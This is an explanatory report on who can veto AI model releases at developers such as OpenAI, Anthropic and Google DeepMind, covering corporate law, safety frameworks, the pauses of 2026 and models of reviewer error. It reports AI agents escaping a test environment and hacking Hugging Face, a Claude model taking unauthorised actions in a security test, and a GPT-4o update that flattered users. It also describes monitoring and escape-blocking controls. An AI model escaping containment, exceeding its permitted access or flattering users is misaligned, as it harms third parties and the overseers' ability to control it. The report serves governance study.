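# Internal safety vetoes at AI developers and how well they last under pressure

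## What is a safety veto, and how does a company create one?

A safety veto is a right to stop an AI developer from training, using or releasing a model on safety grounds. It belongs to someone other than the company's top management, such as a committee of directors, an outside trust, or the technical staff (the researchers and engineers who build and test the models). The rest of the company cannot lawfully ignore it. "Developer" here means a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

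By late 2026 some of those staff were openly worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought human control was falling dangerously far behind the models' power. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), staff also accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety. Whether such staff can act on their concerns depends on details of company law.

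### One launch in three companies

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday its testers find that the model can break into a common kind of hospital network without human help, something the previous version could not do. Customers have signed contracts, and nobody is sure how well the planned safeguards would work.

In a company where staff may only advise, testers write a memo and someone else decides whether to launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder version of this, which happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but they had no measurement to support this, and OpenAI launched the update. Within days it was clear that the model flattered users and fed their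 doubts and anger, and OpenAI rolled the update back. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such problems, even on qualitative evidence alone. This gave the testers' opinion more weight, though OpenAI did not say who would do the blocking. OpenAI could reverse the update because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that had published the model's weights for download could not have done so.

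In a second company, the testers can delay the launch for, say, fourteen days while they rerun the test, try a fix and take the matter to the board. This helps a good deal if two weeks of work will settle what the model can do, but much less if everyone already agrees about the capability and disagrees about whether it matters. In that case, the same executives will face the same choice when the delay ends.

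The third company has a rule that no model ships until the testers sign. They don't sign, so the model doesn't launch on Thursday, though it may still be running inside the company unless the rule covers internal use as well as release. Where the rule came from matters a great deal. If the chief executive wrote it, the chief executive can rewrite it on Wednesday, and the testers can once again only send memos.

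### Who decides in a corporation

In a US corporation, shareholders elect directors, directors appoint the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), and officers delegate tasks and powers to staff. According to Open Casebook, shareholders have no right to direct daily business, because the law gives that job to the board.

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other large US companies, has the standard version of this arrangement. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the code or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board set officers' terms. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without a reason, but a company that staggers its directors' terms can limit removal to misconduct or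 other cause.

Whoever delegates a power can normally take it back. The Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter lets a company appoint officers and agents, but any delegation that empowers them to act for the company stays subject to the board's authority. A head of safety with a written right to block releases therefore keeps that right only as long as the board allows it. The board can't avoid this by making a group of engineers a board committee with the board's own powers, because only directors can sit on such a committee.

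Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assert that no contract can secure a decision right inside an organisation, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. On this view, delegation is a promise that the boss keeps only while it is in the boss's interest. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue instead that a contract, a charter, custom or the law can give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Baker and colleagues seem right about a veto that exists only in a company policy. A veto in a charter is different, because the board cannot amend the important parts of a charter on its own.

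### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole also distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what the organisation decides. A superior can have formal authority without real authority because superiors often know less than the people below them. If a chief executive has formal authority over a launch but cannot interpret the test results, and the testers' aims are not too far from the chief executive's, the chief executive will usually do what the testers recommend. This gives the testers real authority without any formal right to decide.

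In the underlying model, a superior has probability *E* of learning what each option is worth, and a subordinate has probability *e*. Both probabilities rise with effort, which both would rather avoid. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because a blind guess would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way through real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. To use invented numbers, if management understands the results 60% of the time and the testers 50% of the time, the testers' recommendation decides the outcome in 20% of cases. If the testers had formal authority, it would decide the outcome in the full 50% of cases where they are informed.

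Formal authority also affects how hard people look for information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, let *b* be the value to a subordinate of getting his preferred option, β the fraction of that value he can expect when his superior chooses instead, and *E* the probability that the superior is informed. Becoming informed is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to the subordinate at the margin if the superior can overrule him, and (1 − β*E*)*b* if nobody can, which is larger whenever β is below one. With *E* at 60% and β at one half, these values are 0.4*b* and 0.7*b*. Aghion and Tirole conclude that delegation increases the subordinate's initiative but reduces the superior's control. For a developer, this suggests that testers with binding authority would search harder for dangers, and that management would sometimes have to accept refusals it thinks are mistaken.

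The economists' model doesn't fit an AI release perfectly. In the model, nothing happens when both sides are ignorant, whereas a scheduled launch goes ahead. Urgency also complicates the comparison. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with little time checks less and approves more, which gives more real authority to whoever brings the proposal. Three days before a launch, that is probably the product team, while the testers are asking busy people to stop and read something.

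Their paper also covers a middle case called contingent delegation. The subordinate may act without permission and the superior may reverse him, but reversing him is so burdensome that she does it only when a lot is at stake. Their political example is impeachment. An override, a rule that lets another person or body set a veto aside, can work this way if it is burdensome enough to use, for instance because it requires a unanimous board vote or a public explanation. If the override is easy to use, the testers are in more or less the same position as those at the first company.

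### The legal places where a veto can sit

A veto is weakest when it rests on an ordinary company policy, because whoever adopted the policy can change it. A safety framework, a developer's published rules tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, is this kind of policy unless something firmer backs it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examined review bodies that might veto or delay a model's deployment. It found that senior management or the board of directors could disband an internal body at will, and that making its decisions legally binding would be very difficult, if not impossible.

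A company can instead change its directors' duties by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. This gives directors room to refuse a profitable launch. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets the balancing duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware court held that such directors need not seek the highest price for shareholders even when control of the company changes hands, and that it dismissed a suit against directors who had approved a rescue financing.

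The same words also protect a board that approves the launch. Directors owe no duty to members of the public whom the launch might harm. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or in a listed company $2 million in shares if that is less, can sue over how the board balanced competing interests. Becoming a public benefit corporation therefore allows a board to be cautious but gives no one a veto.

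A public benefit corporation's status is easier to remove than it used to be. Mondaq's *Public Benefit Corporations Open for Business in Delaware*, written when the law was new, describes a rule requiring two-thirds of every class of shares to approve before a company could drop the status or change its stated benefits. The current public-benefit provisions contain no such rule, so the general procedure in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* applies. Under that procedure, the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it, though a company's charter can set a stricter requirement.

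Share classes give a veto stronger protection. A class is a category of stock with its own voting or economic rights, and a charter can let one class elect some of the directors, or give those directors extra votes. Only that class can then remove such a director without cause, and any charter amendment that harms the class's powers needs approval from a majority of the class. If the charter requires a supermajority for some action, only the same supermajority can repeal the requirement. Lawyers call this kind of protection entrenchment.

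The charter can also give one of the board's powers to people who are not directors. On a plain reading, that would allow a clause requiring an elected committee of technical staff to consent to each release. Investors would have to accept such a clause, and few seem likely to do so willingly.

A trust can hold special shares, which its trustees vote for a stated purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds a class of shares that elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as outside lawyers, describes who could change its original terms. Trustees and stockholders could change them together, as could trustees and directors in the early period, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders could do so without the trustees. A trust's founding documents generally determine who can amend it, so they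 deserve a closer reading than the list of trustees. A trust of this kind also chooses directors rather than deciding on releases, and those directors may vote to launch.

Finally, a company can create a veto by contract. Schuett and colleagues argue that an outside body can bind the company this way, though they add that the worst legal consequence of a breach would be contractual liability. A rich developer in a hurry might breach the contract and pay. Since 2024, the Delaware Code has also let a company promise its current or prospective stockholders that it will not take a specified action without the consent of named "persons or bodies". Employees who own shares could presumably be parties to such a promise. The company cannot cancel the promise alone unless the contract allows it, but the parties can always agree to end it. A court will not enforce any part of it that conflicts with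 the company's charter.

That provision followed a 2024 ruling by Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery. He struck down consent rights in a shareholder agreement at the investment bank Moelis because they conflicted with the board's authority to manage. Agreements of this kind were already common, and the legislature amended the code the same year to allow them, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision. It held that the disputed rights were at most voidable, meaning valid until someone challenges them in time, according to Stark (2026), *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case*.

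A statute can also create a staff right directly, as European laws on works councils (bodies elected by employees) do for some decisions.

### Objection or consent, one holder or several

Two vetoes with the same legal basis can still work quite differently. Under a right to object, a release goes ahead unless the holder acts, while under a requirement of prior consent, it waits until the holder agrees. The difference matters when the holder does nothing, perhaps because the test results arrived late or the post is vacant. Anyone who wants to get past a right to object can therefore try to keep its holder uninformed until the release date has passed. That doesn't work against a consent requirement, so people who want to get past one may be tempted to replace the holder with someone more likely to agree.

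A company can give a veto to one person or to a group. One person can decide quickly, but management then has only one person to persuade or dismiss. A group spreads that pressure across its members but needs voting rules. If any one of seven members can block, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a harmless model, the group will stop about 30% of harmless models. Requiring a majority to block nearly removes that problem, but the majority may outvote the one specialist who understands the danger. Schuett and colleagues warn that setting the quorum or required majority too high biases a board towards inaction. Inaction stops a model if the company needs the board's consent, but lets it through if the company only has to avoid the board's objection.

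### Who pushes against a veto

Management is the closest source of pressure. It controls salaries, promotions, access to test results and the launch calendar, and it can dissolve a body it created. It can also bypass that body. Axon, which makes tasers, had an outside ethics board on AI and policing, but in 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which was about the strongest action they could take.

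Investors can replace directors, vote for charter amendments, sue if they hold enough stock, or decline to put in more money. Declining to invest requires no legal right, and it may be the most persuasive option when a company must keep buying computing power.

The state can change the law that a veto rests on, as Delaware's legislature did after Moelis, though that change made consent rights safer. Delaware's Attorney General can ask a court to dissolve a company or to stop it from doing business that it has no power to do. Governments are also large customers, and they can take their business elsewhere or go further. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026.

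## Who can stop a model release at the leading developers today?

At all the leading developers, senior managers ordinarily decide whether to release a model. OpenAI appears to be the only one whose published documents also explicitly give a body outside management, a small committee of directors, the power to halt a release. The committee comes at the end of a process in which the company's safety experts only advise.

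### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and it requires safeguards on a Critical model even during development.

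Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

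The recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, because the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". The group therefore has no formal authority over releases, though it may have some in practice. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which at least makes it harder to overrule the group quietly.

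OpenAI may also relax its own requirements in a risk area if a rival releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Even so, a sufficiently careless competitor could lead OpenAI to weaken the rule on which the group bases its advice.

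The group depends on testers whom management can reassign. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The framework also covers AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance, and it requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It applies to models deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

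The difference matters because California's SB 53 penalises developers that violate their own published safety plans. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the penalties apply to the newer document, which lacks the promise to stop developing Critical models. In February 2026, before that document existed, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars if an investigation confirmed the claim. Such a penalty would be small for a developer of OpenAI's size and would come after the release.

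### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee has much more power than the advisory group. It took its present form in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in exchange for commitments from OpenAI.

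According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes the same power and requires the nonprofit and the corporation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. On these issues the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas they would usually balance it against shareholders' financial interests.

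The committee belongs to the nonprofit, whose board also appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He may attend the corporation's board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get, which makes it harder for management to withhold it from him.

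Management would find it difficult to abolish this arrangement by itself. The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Unlike most internal safety bodies, the committee also has an outside party with a reason to sue on its behalf. The attorney general has no express right to forbid such a change, but could argue in court that it broke OpenAI's promise to preserve that authority.

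OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so it isn't clear whether every major release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. It's also unclear whether the committee can pause training. It oversees "model development and deployment", but its express power to halt covers only releases. Its power to demand "mitigation measures" could presumably include demanding a pause in training, though the company could presumably dispute that.

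The committee's independence is also limited. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that it had four members, and that only Kolter did not also sit on the corporation's board. Chief executive Sam Altman had left the year before. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. According to Not For Private Gain, it had not named one by September 2026, and the two directors it had added that July served on both boards. The critics also found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. Its part-time members therefore seem to depend on the company's employees to tell them which concerns need attention.

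### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's equivalent document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which commits the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy. Under the versions in force before February 2026, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model could go ahead, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release. A joint decision gives the officer some power to refuse, but the officer is a senior member of the company (co-founder Jared Kaplan took the post in 2024) and, like the chief executive, is subject to the board's authority.

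The trust's financially disinterested trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors. In version 3.2 of the policy, dated April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and to approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. These changes make the trustees more likely to know about a danger but don't let them refuse a release. To stop one, they would have to persuade the directors or eventually replace them.

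### Google DeepMind and the rest

On paper, Google DeepMind's approach looks more like a veto because it requires consent before release. Under its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, a company governance body must review a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and find it adequate before general release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. However, the governance bodies are internal councils run by the company's own leaders, and nothing in the framework prevents Google from changing their members or powers.

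The 2025 frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and xAI also left the decision with management. Microsoft assigned final approval to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta assigned it to senior leaders. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level, and Microsoft promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. xAI made named staff members the "owners" of particular risks, which may help get problems fixed but doesn't give them the right to block a launch.

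| Body | Who appoints it | Power over a release | Who can override it | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Advises | Chief executive or a delegate | Advises on some cases of both |
| OpenAI: chief executive | The corporation's board | Decides | The board, or the Safety and Security Committee | Decides on both |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Can halt | The nonprofit's board, within the limits of the 2025 agreements | Oversees development; express halting power names only releases |
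| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Decided jointly with the chief executive under the pre-2026 policy | The board | Covered both under the same policy |
| Anthropic: board | The trust and other stockholders | Can overrule management | No one directly, though its electors can replace directors | Both, through its general authority |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees | Cannot block; influences the board | Does not apply | Can request outside review of Risk Reports |
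| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Google's management | Must approve a safety case | Google's senior management | Large-scale internal use in some cases |
| Meta, Microsoft, xAI: senior managers | Each company's leadership | Decide | Each company's board | Varies by framework |

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within weeks of the incident, OpenAI had stopped or slowed several kinds of work.

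OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored some of this work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

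A second reason concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. In early August, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The government does not seem to have ordered the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

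Astra was the first real test of the framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model. The instruction had an effect, but management decided what it meant. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any of its models became Critical but had not done so, so it wrote the new controls when the model already existed and let work that met them continue. Not For Private Gain calls these measures improvised. On August 28 the company restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and announced that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

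OpenAI's pauses look like executive decisions, though made under considerable pressure from events. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. In its announcements, OpenAI described what "we" had paused and credited neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the directors' committee. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

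Anthropic revealed around the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company cut most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Again, there is no public sign that anyone outside management imposed the pause.

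Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. The executives who ordered these pauses also chose when to end them. OpenAI has since moved towards a firmer rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. How much this restrains management will depend on who reads the documents and whether those readers can reject them.

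### Anthropic drops a promise to pause, then pauses anyway

Anthropic once promised something close to the predictable rule that Adler wants. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed, in the first version of its policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic loosened this commitment in a later version, which allowed it to use temporary measures if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could install immediately.

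In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause but kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Under the previous policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes but did not need the trustees' agreement.

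Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Many people at rival companies accept at least part of this. Axios reported that staff from four developers who petitioned the US government for a way to slow AI development said no company could step back alone under such "intense competitive pressure".

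The argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks that summer. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and an exception for competitive pressure will tend to apply at those times. Anthropic could reply that it would rather make no promise than one it expected to break. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders relying on the judgment of the people the promise was supposed to restrain.

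Critics made this point more harshly on November 18, 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

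Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic slowed down without any rule requiring it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

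The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so a figure far below six weeks is plausible, though any estimate this precise depends heavily on its assumptions. The delay seems to do very little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to secure its systems.

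### Has anyone stopped executives who wanted to go ahead?

In no public case has a committee, trust or group of staff at a leading developer blocked a release over executives' objections. The nearest examples come from OpenAI. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more information had also delayed a release on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, counts this as evidence that OpenAI is honouring the committee's power to halt releases.

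A body outside management asked for these delays and had the power to insist, so they were more than voluntary pauses. But Kolter also said there had been no pushback. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Perhaps the executives agreed with the committee, or gave way because they knew it could require the delays. A veto can work well without anyone openly using it, so the lack of a public fight is weak evidence against this one. Still, nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when a delay is expensive and the chief executive objects.

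Secrecy makes the record harder to judge. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The two delays became public only because he testified in court. Other developers may have had similar disputes that never reached court.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a veto covering only releases can miss decisions about internal testing, because there is no launch to approve. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". A week later the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days after that, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain, which describes these events, could not establish whether the directors' committee had heard about the earlier failures.

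OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts its safety, security and research teams if a model seems likely to have violated a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This gives technical staff something like a stop-work power over an individual training run or test. However, management wrote the rule and can change it, and it gives staff no say over whether a finished model should go on sale.

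## When does a veto improve release decisions, and who should hold it?

The holder of a safety veto can err by blocking a safe model or by approving a dangerous one. Adding veto holders reduces the number of dangerous models approved but increases the number of safe models blocked, so a veto can make release decisions better or worse. Which it does depends in large part on how well the holders can tell safe models from dangerous ones and how much harm a bad release would do.

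### Counting both kinds of mistake

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared ways of organising people who all want the right outcome but sometimes misjudge a project. In what they call a hierarchy, two reviewers must both approve a project, whereas in a polyarchy either reviewer can approve it, even if the other turns it down.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer approves a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 81% of safe models pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of unsafe ones (0.3 × 0.3). If either can approve, a model fails only when both reject it, so 99% of safe models pass and 51% of unsafe ones. A developer whose managers can take a refused model to a friendlier reviewer is letting either reviewer approve it, whatever the written policy says.

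Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the calculation to committees of any size. If *n* reviewers must all approve, safe models pass with probability *pⁿ* and unsafe ones with probability *qⁿ*. With five reviewers, these probabilities are about 59% (0.9⁵) and 0.2% (0.3⁵). Five individual vetoes stop almost every unsafe model, but also about four in ten safe ones.

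If it takes two objections to block, a model passes when all five approve or exactly four do. Any of the five could be the lone objector, so the chance of exactly four approvals is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 33%, for a safe model and 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or about 2.8%, for an unsafe one. Adding the earlier figures for five approvals brings the chance of passing to about 92% for a safe model and 3% for an unsafe one.

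| Rule | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 81% | 9% |
| Five reviewers, any one can block | 59% | 0.2% |
| Five reviewers, two objections block | 92% | 3% |
| Five reviewers, three objections block | 99% | 16% |

The two-objection committee beats a single reviewer on both counts. Whether it also beats five individual vetoes depends on the stakes, which Sah and Stiglitz summarise as β, the odds that a proposed project is bad multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a bad project to the gain from a good one. Moving from two objections to individual vetoes lowers the share of safe models released by 33 percentage points and the share of unsafe models released by 2.8 points, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 11.6. If one proposed model in ten is unsafe, individual vetoes are worthwhile only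 if an unsafe release does more than about 100 times as much harm as a safe release does good.

By contrast, with the same share of unsafe models, one reviewer is better than none as long as an unsafe release does at least about 1.3 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Some review is therefore easy to justify, while individual vetoes make sense mainly when a release could be catastrophic. An overly flattering chatbot probably isn't harmful enough to justify an individual veto, but a model that could help someone kill thousands of people might be. Sah and Stiglitz also show that a committee should require more agreement to approve projects as the mix of projects gets worse, which suggests requiring more agreement for release as models become more dangerous.

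These figures leave out the time that reviewing takes. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a chain of reviewers takes longer than a committee whose members all work at once, and that competitors may act in the meantime. But the committee uses more of its members' time, because everyone reviews everything.

The calculation also treats a rejected project as gone for good, whereas a blocked AI model can be resubmitted after a fix. This makes blocking a safe model less harmful, but it also gives an unsafe model more chances to pass. If managers kept resubmitting an unsafe model unchanged, and a new reviewer with the same 30% error rate judged it independently each time, it would pass within three attempts about two-thirds of the time.

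### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Everything so far assumes that one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, this is rarely true, even of people who vote in secret and never talk to each other, because they have often seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position.

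At an AI developer, the shared evidence is mostly test results. Suppose the tests miss the danger in one unsafe model out of ten, and each reviewer approves such models 90% of the time, the same rate as for safe ones. If each reviewer also approves about 23% of the other unsafe models, their overall error rate stays at 30%. Five reviewers with individual vetoes then let through about 6% of unsafe models, instead of the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. Almost all of that 6% are models whose danger the tests missed. Adding reviewers who read the same results doesn't help much, because they can't tell these models from safe ones and can stop more of them only by blocking more safe models too.

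One reviewer with separate evidence can be worth more than several who share the same evidence. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is a rough example. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. Similar ratings were among the measures it used to judge the trial with users, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in that trial. The expert testers who had doubts had different evidence, because they had spent a lot of time talking to the model.

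Reviewers can also share an incentive to approve. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court. Under Talmudic law, it acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. Dewan's explanation is that a ruler who controls a court will get a unanimous verdict whatever the facts, so unanimity may be weaker evidence of guilt than a vote with one dissenter.

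The same reasoning applies to the five reviewers. If they are free to decide, unanimous approval is 243 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If there is a 10% chance that management has pressured all of them into approving, the ratio falls to about 6. A vote of four to one for approval would then be better evidence of safety, with a ratio of nearly 12, because the dissent shows that management did not pressure all five into approving.

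Rejecting every model that a panel approves unanimously would be a bad idea, not least because managers could arrange a token dissent. The Sanhedrin also had its most junior judges vote first, before they could defer to their seniors. That rule is more useful, and a review panel could easily adopt it.

A reviewer whose individual veto matters only if everyone else has approved might drop an objection, assuming that the others know something. Jurors face the same problem when a conviction must be unanimous. One juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted guilty, so a juror with doubts may defer to them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that this reasoning can make it common for juries under a unanimity rule both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty.

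Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people faced a jury-like decision. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, though the groups' overall decisions matched the theory less well. A developer could reduce the problem by having reviewers write down their findings before they learn how anyone else will vote.

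### The most cautious person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem in groups where any member can act alone. Even if everyone means well, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, imported them in 1859, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

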